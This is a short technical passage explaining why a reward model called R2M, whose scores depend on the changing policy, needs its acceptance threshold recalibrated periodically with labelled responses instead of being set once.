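With R2M, the scorer changes at every step, so resetting the threshold once isn't enough. Huang and colleagues found that R2M gave higher rewards than the frozen model during training, so a fixed threshold would accept more responses even if they were no better. The score of a stored response also depends on the policy's hidden states, so it can change when only the policy has been updated. To keep using a threshold, the developer would have to run a set of labelled responses through the current policy and reward model at regular intervals and recompute the threshold from the new scores.
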